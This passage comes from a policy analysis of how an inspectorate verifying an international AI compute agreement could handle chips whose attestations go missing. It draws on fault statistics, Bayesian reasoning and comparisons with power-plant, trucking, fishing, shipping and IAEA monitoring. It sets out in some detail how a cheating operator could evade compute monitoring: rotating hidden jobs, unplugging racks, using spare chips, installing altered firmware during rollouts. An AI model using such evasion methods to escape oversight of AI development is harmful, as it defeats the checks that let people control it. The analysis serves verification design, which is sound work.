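| Cui and colleagues | GPU servers available 99.5 per cent of the time | 50 chips out of service at any moment |

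Most of the table counts failures, while the verifier needs to know how many chips will be silent when a report is due. That number also depends on how many chips each failure takes out and how long the repair lasts:

chips missing = failures per day × chips lost per failure × days to repair

At 2.9 failures a day, with eight chips lost each time and repairs that take two days, about 46 chips would be missing at any given time. If spare parts ran short and repairs took five days, about 115 would be missing, so a late delivery could push an honest cluster past 110 missing chips. But many interruptions end too quickly to cause a missed daily report. When the software on Lablup's cluster restarted failed jobs automatically, the median wait was 11 minutes.

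Delta provides the most direct measurement because its researchers recorded how long servers were out of service. Its servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time over two and a half years, which corresponds to a silence rate of 0.5 per cent if every unavailable server also fails to report. Most of its GPUs are older than the H100, so the rate in a newer cluster could differ considerably.

### Whether 110 is too many

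At a silence rate of 0.5 per cent, the verifier should expect 50 missing reports a day from 10,000 chips. If every chip failed independently of the others, the standard deviation, which measures the usual variation from day to day, would be about 7:

√(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 7

The count of 110 is more than eight standard deviations above 50. Under this assumption, the chance of losing so many reports in one day is less than one in a trillion, so the verifier would conclude that something other than ordinary faults had happened.

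But chips share servers, switches and power supplies. If every fault stops attestations from a whole server of eight GPUs, the expected 50 chips amount to about six servers. The standard deviation rises to about 20 chips, and an honest operator would lose attestations from 110 or more chips on about one day in 200, or nearly twice a year.

The failure of a larger shared part can explain more of the missing reports. A rack with nine of these servers holds 72 chips, and one failed switch or power feed could stop all of them from reporting. That would leave 38 of the 110 missing reports to explain, fewer than the verifier expects on an ordinary day. The total is weak evidence of evasion until the verifier knows which chips didn't report and what they have in common.

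Sometimes a whole cluster stops. Delta's operators announced eight system-wide outages in 855 days. Networks caused three, file systems two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one. None resulted from a GPU error, so an outage rate based only on GPU failures would have missed all of them.

### Why a rare pattern is still probably innocent

Suppose rack failures make gaps of this size more common, so faults alone produce one on about one day in 100. If a prover hiding work always leaves such a gap, the gap is 100 times as likely under evasion as under honest operation. A likelihood ratio of 100 seems like strong evidence.

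The verifier also has to consider how rare evasion is. If it puts the chance that this prover is a cheat at 1 per cent, and expects a cheat to hide work in this way on one day in 1,000, the prior probability of evasion on any given day is one in 100,000. Over 100,000 days of monitoring, faults would produce about 1,000 such gaps and evasion would produce one, so the probability that this gap hides a violation is about 0.1 per cent.

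Specific intelligence can change the result. If a credible source had warned that the prover planned a secret run that week, the verifier might start from a 1 per cent probability for that day, and the same gap would raise it to 50 per cent. Without such a warning, the gap justifies little more than asking the prover about it.

### How much work a tolerance can hide

An inspectorate can't investigate every broken chip, so an agreement will probably let some share of reports go missing without question. That tolerance sets an upper limit on the work a prover can hide behind faults:

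hidden operations = tolerated share × chips × seconds × operations per second per chip

Take a tolerance of 1 per cent, a cluster of 10,000 chips and a period of 90 days. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 40 per cent of the round peak figure used earlier, the prover could hide

0.01 × 10,000 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations

That is about 3 per cent of a ceiling of 10^25 operations, and about half the computation used to train Chinchilla. At this pace the prover would need eight years to reach the ceiling. A prover with a million chips and the same percentage could hide 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, three times the ceiling. An agreement that sets only a percentage would therefore let the largest provers hide the most computation, while a fixed allowance of chip-hours would set the same limit for every prover.

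A tighter tolerance produces more false alarms. With whole-server faults and a silence rate of 0.5 per cent, an honest cluster would exceed a 1 per cent limit on about four days a year, even without rack failures. With a 2 per cent limit, these alarms would almost disappear, but the prover could hide twice as much work.

Two loopholes could undermine the limit. First, operators keep spare chips to replace ones that fail, and Cui and colleagues projected that large systems like Delta would need between 5 and 20 per cent extra. If the agreement excuses switched-off spares from reporting, even 5 per cent of this cluster would provide 500 chips that send no attestations, enough for about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. Second, if the agreement limits only how long each chip may go without attesting, a prover could rotate the hidden job among different chips, saving the weights and reloading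 them on the next set, just as operators do after an honest failure. The limit therefore has to apply to the total missing chip-hours across the whole fleet, spares included.

### Power and traffic during the gap

A server that is switched off draws no power. If a meter outside the prover's control reads zero throughout the gap in attestations, and inspectors can establish that the chips were never removed, the chips did no hidden work. The verifier can then close the case without knowing why the attestations stopped, since a breakdown doesn't violate the agreement.

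A high power reading is harder to interpret. Lablup's cluster has physically separate networks for data exchanged between GPUs, storage traffic, and management messages. If attestations travel over the management network, a broken switch there could stop the reports while a declared training job continued at full power. Repairs can also draw power, as when ByteDance's staff run stress tests on suspect GPUs. A cheat whose chips were doing forbidden work could offer either explanation. They could also move the chips to an unmetered building, leaving the meter with an accurate reading of zero, so the meter can't replace a check that the chips are present.

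Operating data from before the gap can also help. Sun and colleagues built a system that predicts GPU faults from such data, with power draw as the top-ranked warning sign. For the faults it detected, the median warning came 17 to 36 hours before the repair ticket, depending on fault type. The system warned of 80 per cent of overheating faults but only a third of serious memory errors.

If a prover blames overheating for a chip that showed no warning, the lack of a warning is evidence against that explanation. An overheating fault would lack a warning 20 per cent of the time, while a chip that somebody unplugged would almost always lack one. A missing warning is therefore at most 5 times as likely if the chip was unplugged as if it overheated. For a memory error the ratio is at most 1.5, which is almost no evidence.

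A cheat could avoid this test by choosing chips that already show warning signs. Many working chips would show them, since between a third and nearly four-fifths of the system's warnings were false. The cheat could also edit the readings if they come from its own machines. Missing readings are weak evidence of evasion, because Sun and colleagues found that some readings disappear for days in ordinary operation.

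Network traffic offers a similar test, because chips that train a model together exchange data constantly and a dead chip sends nothing. Traffic from a server during the gap contradicts a claim that the server had failed, though a fault could still have blocked only its attestations. A cheater could avoid visible traffic by keeping the hidden job inside one server or rack whose internal links the verifier doesn't monitor. A rack of 72 chips could train a small model this way, so a lack of traffic is weak evidence of a fault unless the power reading was also low.

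### When the gap began and which chips it affected

If a vendor's service failed, other operators should have lost their reports at the same time, and the verifier can ask them whether they did. The vendor may also keep a public record of outages. Nvidia (2025) lists its attestation, reference-value and revocation services separately on a status page, but the page's notice of a disruption on 10 June 2025 refers only to "NGC services", the company's cloud platform, and doesn't identify which parts went down. Pingoru's *Is NVIDIA NGC down?* (2026), from a company that tracks such notices, lists 15 incidents in a year and names none of those three services among the most affected.

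A cheat could wait for a real outage and start its hidden work then. This would cover the work only until the service returned, because a chip still sending no attestations after that would need another explanation. The verifier should also note gaps that begin soon after it announces an inspection. One such gap proves little in a cluster where several things break every day, but repeated ones are harder to dismiss.

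The location of the missing chips narrows the possible causes. A failed switch or power feed cuts off everything attached to it, including the CPUs and any monitoring devices that have no backup connection. If the GPUs in a rack stop reporting while other equipment on the same switch still responds, the switch can't be the cause. If 110 chips went missing from 110 different servers while the other seven GPUs in each server kept reporting, the failure of a shared switch or power feed wouldn't explain it, but a faulty software update that reached only some chips might.

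A cluster of missing attestations doesn't by itself distinguish a fault from evasion, because a cheat would also prefer neighbouring chips. Salpekar and colleagues found that messages between racks in the same zone of Meta's network took seven times as long to arrive as messages within a rack. Someone hiding a training run would therefore use a whole rack if possible, and could unplug the rack's outside switch to make the missing attestations look like the result of a network fault. Inspectors would have to look for other connections between the machines.

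### Chips that fail again and again

Repeatedly missing attestations from the same machines do not by themselves indicate evasion, because honestly run clusters also have a few servers that cause repeated problems. In a 73-day study by Lablup, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators withheld a server from training jobs, although some of these exclusions were precautionary and did not follow a confirmed defect. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations and similar numerical errors to seven servers.

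A cheat could designate a few servers as unreliable and use them for forbidden work whenever they are reported down. The agreement can discourage this by requiring the prover to replace any server that goes silent too often and hand the old one to the inspectors. This takes away chips the cheat needs, while costing an honest operator only a machine that was already giving it trouble.

### Examining the chip and checking the explanation

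Inspectors can also test the chip that the prover says is broken. A defect that matches the claimed fault supports the prover's account, but it doesn't show when the chip broke. A cheating prover could finish its hidden job and then damage the chip. It could also present a different chip that broke months earlier. A dead chip can't sign a challenge to prove its identity, so inspectors would need a physical record of each chip from the initial count, such as photographs of markings that are hard to copy.

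A chip that works during the inspection doesn't prove that the prover lied, because many faults disappear after a restart. Salpekar and colleagues report that investigations of corrupted calculations took from several hours to several days, even though Meta had a strong incentive to find the cause. Meta has a much faster tool for jobs that hang, which identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 injected failures in tests. The tool keeps its data in the servers' memory, so a prover would have to copy the data elsewhere before a restart erased it.

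An explanation is more persuasive if the prover gives it before the verifier asks. A prover that announces maintenance on 72 chips a day ahead can't be inventing a story to fit a gap the verifier has already noticed. Checking a few announcements at random would make it risky for a prover to hide work behind a steady stream of them, because each one tells the verifier when and where to send an inspector.

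Honest operators can't always report a fault before someone asks about it. Phala learned of its own outage from a customer's complaint, although its server had logged an error at 23:43, as soon as the trouble began. If a prover sends the verifier hashes of its logs throughout the day, it can later produce such an entry and show that it existed before anyone asked. A cheating prover could log false errors in advance, but it would have to decide what they said before knowing what the verifier would ask and what the meters would record.

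An operator who switches off a rack and moves its chips to another building would pass both the power and traffic tests, so the verifier shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence for a fault. Finding the chips in the rack under an unbroken seal would rule out that kind of evasion.

### Reports that arrive but fail the check

A report with a valid signature and an unexpected measurement is more useful to the verifier than a missing report, because it contains the hash of whatever the chip was running. The verifier can ask the prover for a file that matches the hash. If the file is a genuine update that the vendor signed but hadn't yet added to its reference values, the mismatch is explained. If the prover can't supply a matching file or setting, a late reference value is no longer a plausible explanation.

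Nvidia's guide attributes such mismatches to wrong settings, an altered device, altered software or harmful activity, and a single failed check doesn't show which. If other operators' machines fail with the same hash after the same update, the update is probably the cause. But a cheat could install altered firmware during a genuine rollout, hoping to go unnoticed among the failures. The verifier therefore has to compare the hashes chip by chip, because a count of failures would mix altered machines with those running the genuine update.

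Monitoring running software can both raise false alarms and miss evasion. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes experiments by Ruffin and colleagues on continuous checks with Keylime, an open-source attestation tool. Unexpected operating-system updates set off false alarms on honest machines. The researchers also found five weaknesses that would let an attacker evade the mechanism Keylime uses to measure files. Loosening the rules to stop the false alarms could make evasion even easier.

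Ordinary repair practice can destroy the evidence. When a machine fails attestation, Google stops giving it work and automatically tries to reinstall its software. Nvidia advises users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again. These steps make sense for a company that wants its machines working again, but a prover under an agreement could erase altered firmware by following them. The agreement should require operators to copy the firmware and logs, and send the inspectorate a hash of the copies, before they repair anything.

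An agreement that punished anomalous reports more severely than missing ones would encourage cheaters to unplug their chips, because a chip with altered firmware shows that something is wrong only if it reports. An agreement should therefore set a single allowance that covers both anomalous and missing reports.

Audits of training records can also fail in ambiguous ways. Cankaya's draft for MIRI treats a missing or mismatched record as an outright failure by the prover. If a rerun doesn't reproduce the recorded output, the draft calls for an investigation, since the settings may be false, the equipment faulty or the workload different from the one declared. It also calls for one if the two sides' computers disagree. The strict rule for records is easier to defend than a similar rule for missing chip attestations, because an operator can keep spare copies of its files but can't prevent its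 GPUs from breaking.

### The attribution problem

A failed check does not show whether the cause was an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or checking software that mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The threat of detection deters cheats much less if they can pass off their failures as malfunctions. But a verifier that treats every malfunction as a violation will soon destroy the agreement through false accusations. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

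The problem weakens an argument that MIRI's scheme relies on. The scheme assumes a covert adversary, one that wants to avoid being caught. The concept and the deterrence rule described earlier come from *Security Against Covert Adversaries* by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Unlike an openly hostile attacker, which can try as often as it likes, a covert one fails if the verifier catches it even once, so checking random samples, which takes little work, can deter it.

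If the cheat can blame a malfunction, the verifier may notice the anomaly and still not catch the cheat. The condition for deterrence becomes

chance of noticing × chance that an inquiry finds intent × loss > gain

If the verifier notices every gap, but only 2 per cent of inquiries into gaps that hide forbidden work end in a finding of intent, the loss from a finding must exceed 50 times the gain from evasion to deter it. A prover that needed 90 such gaps, each investigated separately, would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one finding. If the verifier accepted a single excuse, such as a faulty switch, for all 90, the risk would remain at 2 per cent. Verifiers should therefore accept an explanation only for a stated period, and test it again if the gaps continue after the repair.

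The verifier can also cause faults. Cankaya notes that a device supplied by the verifier could deliberately produce a wrong result, and that the failure could leak one bit of the prover's secrets. Both sides would therefore agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before suspecting the device's owner. A vendor that revoked honest chips' certificates under pressure from its government, as described earlier, would do more damage. Investigators must be able to conclude that the verifier or the vendor caused the gap in attestations.

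### An inquiry that reaches a finding

Cankaya recommends testing the system before use to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on a series of steps in which the prover discloses more and more. The steps must end by attributing the anomaly to either technical error or malice. In the draft, Cankaya does not specify the steps and asks readers to propose them. One possible series appears below, with illustrative deadlines.

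| Step | Deadline | What happens | What would end the inquiry here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second challenge | 3 hours | The appraiser challenges each silent chip again and records which of the five outcomes results | A valid fresh report; the gap still counts against the allowance |
| Explanation | 1 day | The prover gives a cause for each group of chips and opens log entries it had already committed to | Confirmation from the vendor, other operators or an earlier maintenance notice, for a gap within the allowance |
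| Readings | 3 days | The verifier compares power and traffic with the explanation | Evidence that the chips were present and switched off |
| Inspection | 10 days | Inspectors locate the chips, check them against the register and secure the part that the prover blames | A defect that accounts for every silent chip and matches the readings |
| Joint examination | 60 days | Experts from both sides and a neutral laboratory examine the part, the logs and the records of declared jobs | A finding of error or intent |

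The early steps take little effort, reveal little about the prover's business, and would resolve most faults, so an honest operator would rarely have to let inspectors into the building. *MCCL* cites research in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, so many such problems would have passed by the time of a second challenge three hours later.

The final step needs a rule for evidence that remains unclear. If the prover preserved everything required and allowed access, the experts could record an error and count the missing chip-hours against its allowance. If the prover reinstalled the software or discarded the chip after receiving notice of the inquiry, the agreement could treat that as a violation in itself. The experts would then not need to infer a secret training run from missing evidence.

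The inquiry into the 110 missing reports might go as follows. The 38 scattered chips answer the second challenge, but the 72 in one rack don't. The probability of evasion is still about 0.1 per cent. The meters then show that the rack drew full power all day, and the prover says that a management switch failed while a declared job continued. If full power is 20 times as probable under hidden work as under an honest rack fault, the probability of evasion rises to 2 per cent. Inspectors then test the switch and find no fault. Because faults can be intermittent, the verifier might judge this result only 25 times as probable under hidden work as under an honest fault, which raises the probability of evasion to about a third.

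At this point the most useful evidence is the record of the declared job. If the prover had committed to that rack's part of the work during the day, and a rerun reproduces it, the chips' time is accounted for and the inquiry ends in a finding of error. If that record omits the rack, a further likelihood ratio of 50 would raise the probability of evasion to about 96 per cent. These ratios are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others. Even a finding of intent would cover only 72 chips for one day, or about 2.5 × 10^21 operations. That would violate a ban on undeclared runs, but it is only 0.025 per cent of a ceiling of 10^25.

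## How other monitoring regimes treat a device that goes silent

An inquiry into a silent rack could take sixty days, and an agreement has to specify how to count its chips in the meantime. Regulators of power plants, trucks, fishing boats and tankers have faced the same problem for years, because their monitoring devices also break. Their rules differ mainly in what replaces the missing data and whether the operator may keep working.

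### Substituting a high figure

American power plants measure the pollution in their chimneys with continuous monitors. A plant must give up an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits, so it would profit from a broken monitor if the missing hours counted as zero. The federal rule *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* (eCFR) instead requires the operator to fill in a figure for every missing hour. The figure depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, roughly the share of the plant's operating hours for which it has produced valid data.

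| Monitor's availability | Length of the gap | Sulphur dioxide figure for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
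| 80% to 90% | Any | The highest of the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | The highest concentration the plant could potentially emit |

Suppose a plant usually records 100 parts per million, with a 90th percentile of 150, a recent maximum of 220 and a potential maximum of 2,000. If its monitor fails for 30 hours, the plant reports a substitute value for each hour, and nobody has to establish why the monitor failed. The substitute is 150 when the monitor's availability is 96 per cent, 220 when it is 85 per cent, and 2,000 when it is 79 per cent.

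The operator can use other evidence to reduce or avoid the penalty for missing data. According to J. J. Keller's *Units with add-on emission controls*, a plant that removes pollutants from its exhaust may use a lower substitute figure for its missing emissions data if operating data show that the equipment was working properly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the plant needs no substitute figures if a backup monitor recorded the data and had passed certification before the gap began.

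An AI agreement could copy this by assuming that every silent chip ran at its peak speed. The rack of 72 chips would be counted as performing about 6.2 × 10^21 operations on its silent day. A prover would gain nothing from silencing a chip and running it harder, since no chip can exceed its peak. If an independent power meter showed that the chips were off, the count would fall to zero, much as the plant's operating data lower its figure.

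The comparison with emissions monitoring fails when substituted values are counted against a limit. Emissions from different hours add up to a total, and a plant that has to report more can buy more allowances. A compute ceiling usually applies to a single training run, and a silent chip's hours belong to no known run. The verifier could add them all to the prover's largest declared run. With the 0.5 per cent silence rate used earlier, this would add about 1.6 × 10^24 operations a year for a prover with 10,000 chips, which could stay under a ceiling of 10^25 by keeping its runs well below it. For a prover with a million chips, ordinary faults would add sixteen times the ceiling. Substitution would therefore need either good power meters or a separate annual limit on unexplained computing. It would not help enforce a ban on undeclared runs of any size, because an estimate of operations cannot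 show whether such a run took place.

The availability figure works better as a limit on cumulative downtime. The eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* requires operators to calculate and record it continuously, and a plant with a poor record loses the lenient treatment even for a one-hour gap. The thresholds for chips would have to be much tighter, because 5 per cent of a 10,000-chip cluster could do hidden work equal to more than half the ceiling in a year.

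### A paper log and eight days to repair

Truck drivers in the United States may drive only a limited number of hours, and most trucks carry an electronic logging device (ELD) that takes its data from the engine. If the device fails, the federal rule reprinted in J. J. Keller's *ELD malfunctions and data diagnostic events* (2026) gives the driver 24 hours to notify the trucking company in writing. The driver must also reconstruct on paper any missing records for the current day and the previous seven, and keep paper records until the company repairs the device, which it must do within eight days.

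*ELD Malfunctions and Data Diagnostic Events FAQs* (2022), from FMCSA, the American trucking regulator, defines faults by measurable thresholds. A power malfunction, for example, means the electronic logging device (ELD) was without power for at least 30 minutes of driving in a 24-hour period. Lesser problems count as "data diagnostic events", which the driver can usually clear. Drivers need a paper log only if the malfunction prevents the device from recording hours accurately and showing them to an inspector.

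A company that needs more than eight days can apply for an extension within five days of the driver's notice. The application must list each device's serial number and describe what the company has done to repair the device. Until the agency decides, the company counts as compliant if the paper logs continue. A driver who uses paper logs for more than eight days risks being ordered off the road, according to Motive, which sells the devices.

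The equivalent device in Europe is the tachograph. The tachograph regulation of the European Union (2024) requires an approved workshop to repair a broken one as soon as circumstances permit. If the truck can't return to its base within a week, the tachograph must be repaired on the way. Drivers meanwhile write down their hours by hand and sign the sheet, and national authorities must have the power to take a truck off the road if its tachograph hasn't been repaired. Inspectors with evidence for a reasonable suspicion of fraud can send a truck to a workshop for tests, which may include a search for manipulation devices that are illegal even to carry.

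A driver's handwritten log is useful because an inspector can compare it with toll records, fuel receipts and the customer's note of when the goods arrived, most of them made by people with no stake in the driver's hours. A training run may leave no evidence outside the prover's control except its power draw and heat, and neither identifies the job. A prover's handwritten account of what a silent rack was doing would therefore be little better than the bare declarations regulators rely on now.

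A fallback record for chips would have to be testable on its own. The prover could commit to the silent rack's weights every hour by sending hashes over another route, and the verifier could later rerun a sample of the work. This would be much stronger evidence than a paper log, but only if a rerun reproduces the original closely enough. It would help only with chips that still work but can't attest, for example because a management switch has failed, since a dead chip has no job to record.

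The eight-day trucking deadline also needs changing for chips. Trucks need time to reach a workshop, and a company loses a truck's income while it is stopped. An operator may wait longer for the manufacturer to fix a broken GPU, but can unplug it within hours and lose very little capacity. An agreement could therefore set a short deadline for switching off a silent chip and putting it under seal, and leave the repair time open. The parties would then not have to argue about what counts as a "reasonable" repair time, the standard in the March version of the Chip Security Act. The trucking rule on extensions would be risky to copy, because a prover could apply for one just to keep its chips unmonitored while the inspectorate worked through its backlog.

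### A boat that may not leave port

Fishing boats in the European Union carry tracking devices that regularly send their position to a national monitoring centre. Under rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025) that have applied since 10 January 2026, a captain whose device fails at sea must send the boat's position by other means at least every four hours. The centre's records distinguish these positions from automatic ones. If the captain misses a manual report as well, the boat must send the data immediately or return to port.

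Once in port, the boat can't leave until the authorities of its home country confirm that the device works. They may let it leave before then to get to a repair or, in exceptional cases, when the repair is late. The captain needs their approval to remove the device, even to have it fixed.

After 12 hours without data, the centre must notify the captain or, failing that, the boat's operator. If this happens more than three times in a calendar year, the home country must have the device thoroughly checked and investigate whether somebody tampered with it. A device doesn't count as failed if the boat is under 12 metres long and merely outside network coverage.

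Enforcement can be slower than these intervals suggest. Devon and Severn IFCA's *DSIFCA 04_25* (2025) describes a case in south-west England, which has its own rules. A boat's tracker stopped sending valid positions in September 2024, and the fisheries authority's officers began investigating about four months later, on 20 January 2025. They used the national database to confirm when the positions had stopped, wrote to the owner and captain, and asked the supplier how often the device should transmit. The boat had broken its permit conditions because the tracker wasn't working, so the officers did not have to show where it had fished.

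A duty to stop work would disrupt a data centre less than a fishing boat, because switching off 72 silent chips removes 0.7 per cent of a 10,000-chip cluster's capacity, and operators keep spares. Under the European rules, a boat with a failed device may finish its trip as long as the manual reports arrive. It would be sensible to let a chip with a good fallback record finish its training job too, though the agreement would need a maximum period because training runs can last for months. Outages at the vendor's attestation service would need an exemption like the one for small boats out of coverage, because otherwise one company's server failure could stop every compliant data centre at once.

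A patrol or harbour master can see whether a boat has sailed, however, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2196* (2025) notes that member states must act when a sighting doesn't match their data. Checking whether a rack has stopped takes a meter or an inspector in the building. A boat's own government also enforces the order to stay in port, which works because the government isn't the suspect. If a state is the prover, it would be enforcing the order against itself, so the other side needs to be able to check that the power is off.

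The limit of three silences a year would work for individual servers but not for the whole cluster. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues measured at Meta, the cluster would have about three failures a day and exceed the limit on its second day. One server would average 0.85 a year. If failures were random and each one stopped attestation for long enough to count, about 14 of the 1,250 servers would have more than three in a year, few enough for inspectors to examine. But a server could also go silent for a month three times a year without exceeding the limit, unless the agreement counted missing hours as well.

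### When a ship's signal disappears

Most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). Tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions often switch it off. *Guidance to Address Illicit Shipping and Sanctions Evasion Practices* (2020), from the State Department, the Coast Guard and the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), accepts that safety may justify switching AIS off and that transmission is sometimes poor. It suggests that ports consider investigating a ship that can't explain its AIS history, and consider refusing it entry if they find illicit activity.

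OFAC's *Guidance for Shipping and Maritime Stakeholders on Detecting and Mitigating Iranian Oil* (2025) adds that a crew that switches off its ship's transponder for a legitimate safety reason should document the circumstances and share the record with the ship's owners, charterers and flag registry where appropriate. A gap in transmission calls for deeper checks when there are other warning signs, such as a suspicious certificate of origin. Registries should also check where the ship was using a second tracking system, Long-Range Identification and Tracking. When OFAC acted against the tanker MS Enola in December 2024, the evidence included millions of barrels received from a sanctioned Iranian ship as well as a switched-off transponder.

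European law can penalise the gap more directly. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub quotes a sanctions rule that, since July 2023, has barred ships from EU ports if authorities have reasonable cause to suspect, even without proof, that they illegally disabled their AIS while carrying certain restricted oil. But Lloyd's List's *EU and US struggling to match sanctions rhetoric with enforcement* reported that, under the EU's guidance, a ban lasts for only one voyage and enforcement depends largely on cooperation between member states.

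This approach suits private companies that buy or rent chips, because other companies can refuse to deal with them. OFAC suggests that shipping contracts allow termination for repeated manipulation of a ship's position. A chip vendor could likewise refuse new hardware or support to a customer with repeated unexplained gaps. A refusal would matter less to a state with its own chips.

A tanker that goes silent also has to deliver its cargo somewhere, and OFAC notes that chemical tests can show that oil came from Iranian fields. A model's weights fit on a few disks and are easy to copy, and the developer may never release the model. Even if the verifier of an AI agreement obtained the weights, it would have no established test for which chips trained the model or when. It therefore can't count on evidence turning up later and has to gather more while the device is silent.

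### The missing recording at Karaj

Cameras in nuclear facilities let the IAEA maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that spares inspectors from measuring everything again. If a camera watching a store of nuclear material fails, inspectors can often restore that knowledge by measuring the material.

This remedy was not available at a workshop in Karaj, near Tehran, where Iran made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. An attack in June 2021 damaged the site, and Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras. When inspectors examined them in September, one was destroyed and its storage medium was missing, and another was badly damaged. Iran attributed the damage to the attack. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, publicly called the recording's disappearance strange. The two sides did not agree to install new cameras until December, so any production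 there in the previous six months went unrecorded.

The IAEA reported that the gap in its footage from Iran had seriously harmed its ability to restore continuity of knowledge, but it didn't treat the missing footage as proof that Iran had diverted parts. There was no agreed rule on what a missing recording meant, so the gap mostly hurt the IAEA, which had lost information its inspectors could not recover by visiting.

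Inspectors can recount AI chips after a gap in monitoring, as they can remeasure uranium. But they can't count the computations the chips did during the gap, just as they could not count centrifuge parts that had already left Karaj. Daily attestations have an advantage over cameras that store their recordings on site, because the verifier already holds every report sent before a device fails.

### Which rules to combine

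| Regime | What the regulator assumes at first | Who bears the cost | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants, United States | Emissions were at least near normal; after many outages, the highest possible | The plant | No fixed limit; the figures get worse |
| Truck ELDs, United States | The device broke | The company repairs it; the driver keeps a paper log | 8 days, with possible extensions |
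| Tachographs, EU | The device broke, unless there is evidence of fraud | The company, which may lose use of the truck | As soon as possible; on the road if the truck can't return within a week |
| Fishing boats, EU | The device broke; tampering becomes a question after the third silence in a year | The owner, whose boat stays in port | No set limit, but normally no new trip before repair |
| Ships' AIS | There may be a good reason, but other signs can make the gap suspicious | The shipowner, and companies that have to check | None |
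| IAEA cameras at Karaj | Nothing about the cause | Mainly the inspectorate | None agreed |

The best combination for chips borrows mostly from the fishing rules. The prover would have a set time after a missed attestation, for example 12 hours, to either switch the chip off under an independent meter or start sending hourly hashes of its work. A chip that did neither would count against an annual budget as if it had run at peak speed, and its operator would have broken the agreement whatever the chip was doing. If the budget ran out, the prover would have to stop using silent chips, even those sending hourly hashes.

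Under these rules, the verifier could have found a breach in the case of the silent rack by the next morning from the meter reading and the missing hashes, without combining several uncertain likelihood ratios or deciding whether the switch had really failed. This breach would be less serious than a hidden training run, and the agreement should punish it less severely.

The rule would be unfair to an honest prover if the same broken switch also blocked the hashes. The fishing rules avoid this by having each country publish how captains may report when the tracker fails. A hash is short enough for an operator to read to the inspectorate by phone.

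## Chain of custody from the chip to the tribunal

A hash that an operator reads out over the phone helps in a dispute only if both sides can later establish who read it, who wrote it down and when. Investigators call the documented history of a piece of evidence its chain of custody. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the traditional version as a list of who had access to the evidence, when and for what purpose, from collection to the courtroom.

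CEN's *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* (2024), a European specification for evidence from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive incidents, has fields for the current holder, the time and place of each transfer, and the package that carried the evidence. The International Criminal Court also requires the identity of the source and details of the original author and recipient, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*. A chip's report has no human author, so the source and author details would have to identify the device that made it and the people who installed and maintained that device.

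Suppose the rack of 72 chips that stopped attesting also had a network tap of the kind MIRI proposes, and that at 14:05 that day the tap hashed one megabyte of traffic leaving the rack. The prover kept the traffic and the verifier received the hash. If the prover later says that a declared job was running, the traffic may support the claim, and the hash shows that the prover didn't invent the traffic afterwards.

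| Step | What can go wrong | Record that rules it out | Who should hold that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | The tap watches the wrong cable, or somebody feeds it false traffic | Installation file, seals, entry logs | Both sides |
| Signing | Somebody copies the tap's key | Register of keys, log of access to the device | Both sides |
| Time-stamping | A clock is wrong, or somebody backdates the entry | Time-stamps from two authorities | Both sides and the authorities |
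| Transmission | A hash goes missing, or the sides claim to have seen different ones | Daily receipt with both signatures | Both sides |
| Storage | The prover loses the traffic, or the verifier loses the hashes | Storage log, regular hash checks | Prover for the traffic, both sides for the hashes |
| Retrieval | The prover produces the wrong file | Retrieval log, match with the hash | Both sides |
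| Analysis | The software is faulty or rigged | Same result from separately built computers | Each laboratory |
| Presentation | A summary leaves out failed checks | The complete custody file | The tribunal |

The hash changes which custody steps matter most. A blood sample could be swapped at any handover, so a gap of one afternoon in its records can ruin the evidence. If a file matches the hash that the verifier received at 14:05, it hardly matters who has held the file since. The custody records must still show that the tap was working correctly and had not been tampered with when it made the hash, and someone must be able to produce the file. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) makes a similar point about software audits, where hashes alone do not prove when or where a program ran.

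### Before the tap makes its first hash

A signature can't show that the tap sat on the right cable. A prover could run a second cable past it or play recorded traffic into it, and every hash would still have a valid signature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a tap in detail but assumes that guards or sensors make all traffic pass through it. MIRI's draft calls for continuous monitoring of the cabling, everyone who enters the building, and the equipment they touch. It leaves open how to install the taps securely and power them.

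The IAEA has dealt with this problem for decades, because its cameras and sensors stand in plants that belong to the states it inspects. It uses the word "authentication" for assurance that data come from a known instrument and that nobody has altered, removed or replaced them. Besides signing images inside the camera, the agency houses equipment in enclosures that show tampering and closes them with seals. Its traditional metal seals have random marks inside the cap. Staff photograph the marks before a seal is used and compare them when an inspector brings it back, which should expose a replica. At important points the agency uses two devices that work on different principles, such as a camera and a seal, so that one method of tampering won't defeat both.

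Joint sealing extends this to two parties who distrust each other. Each puts a seal on the tap's housing, so neither can open it without breaking the other's seal. The seals guard against the verifier adding a spying device and the prover falsifying the hashes.

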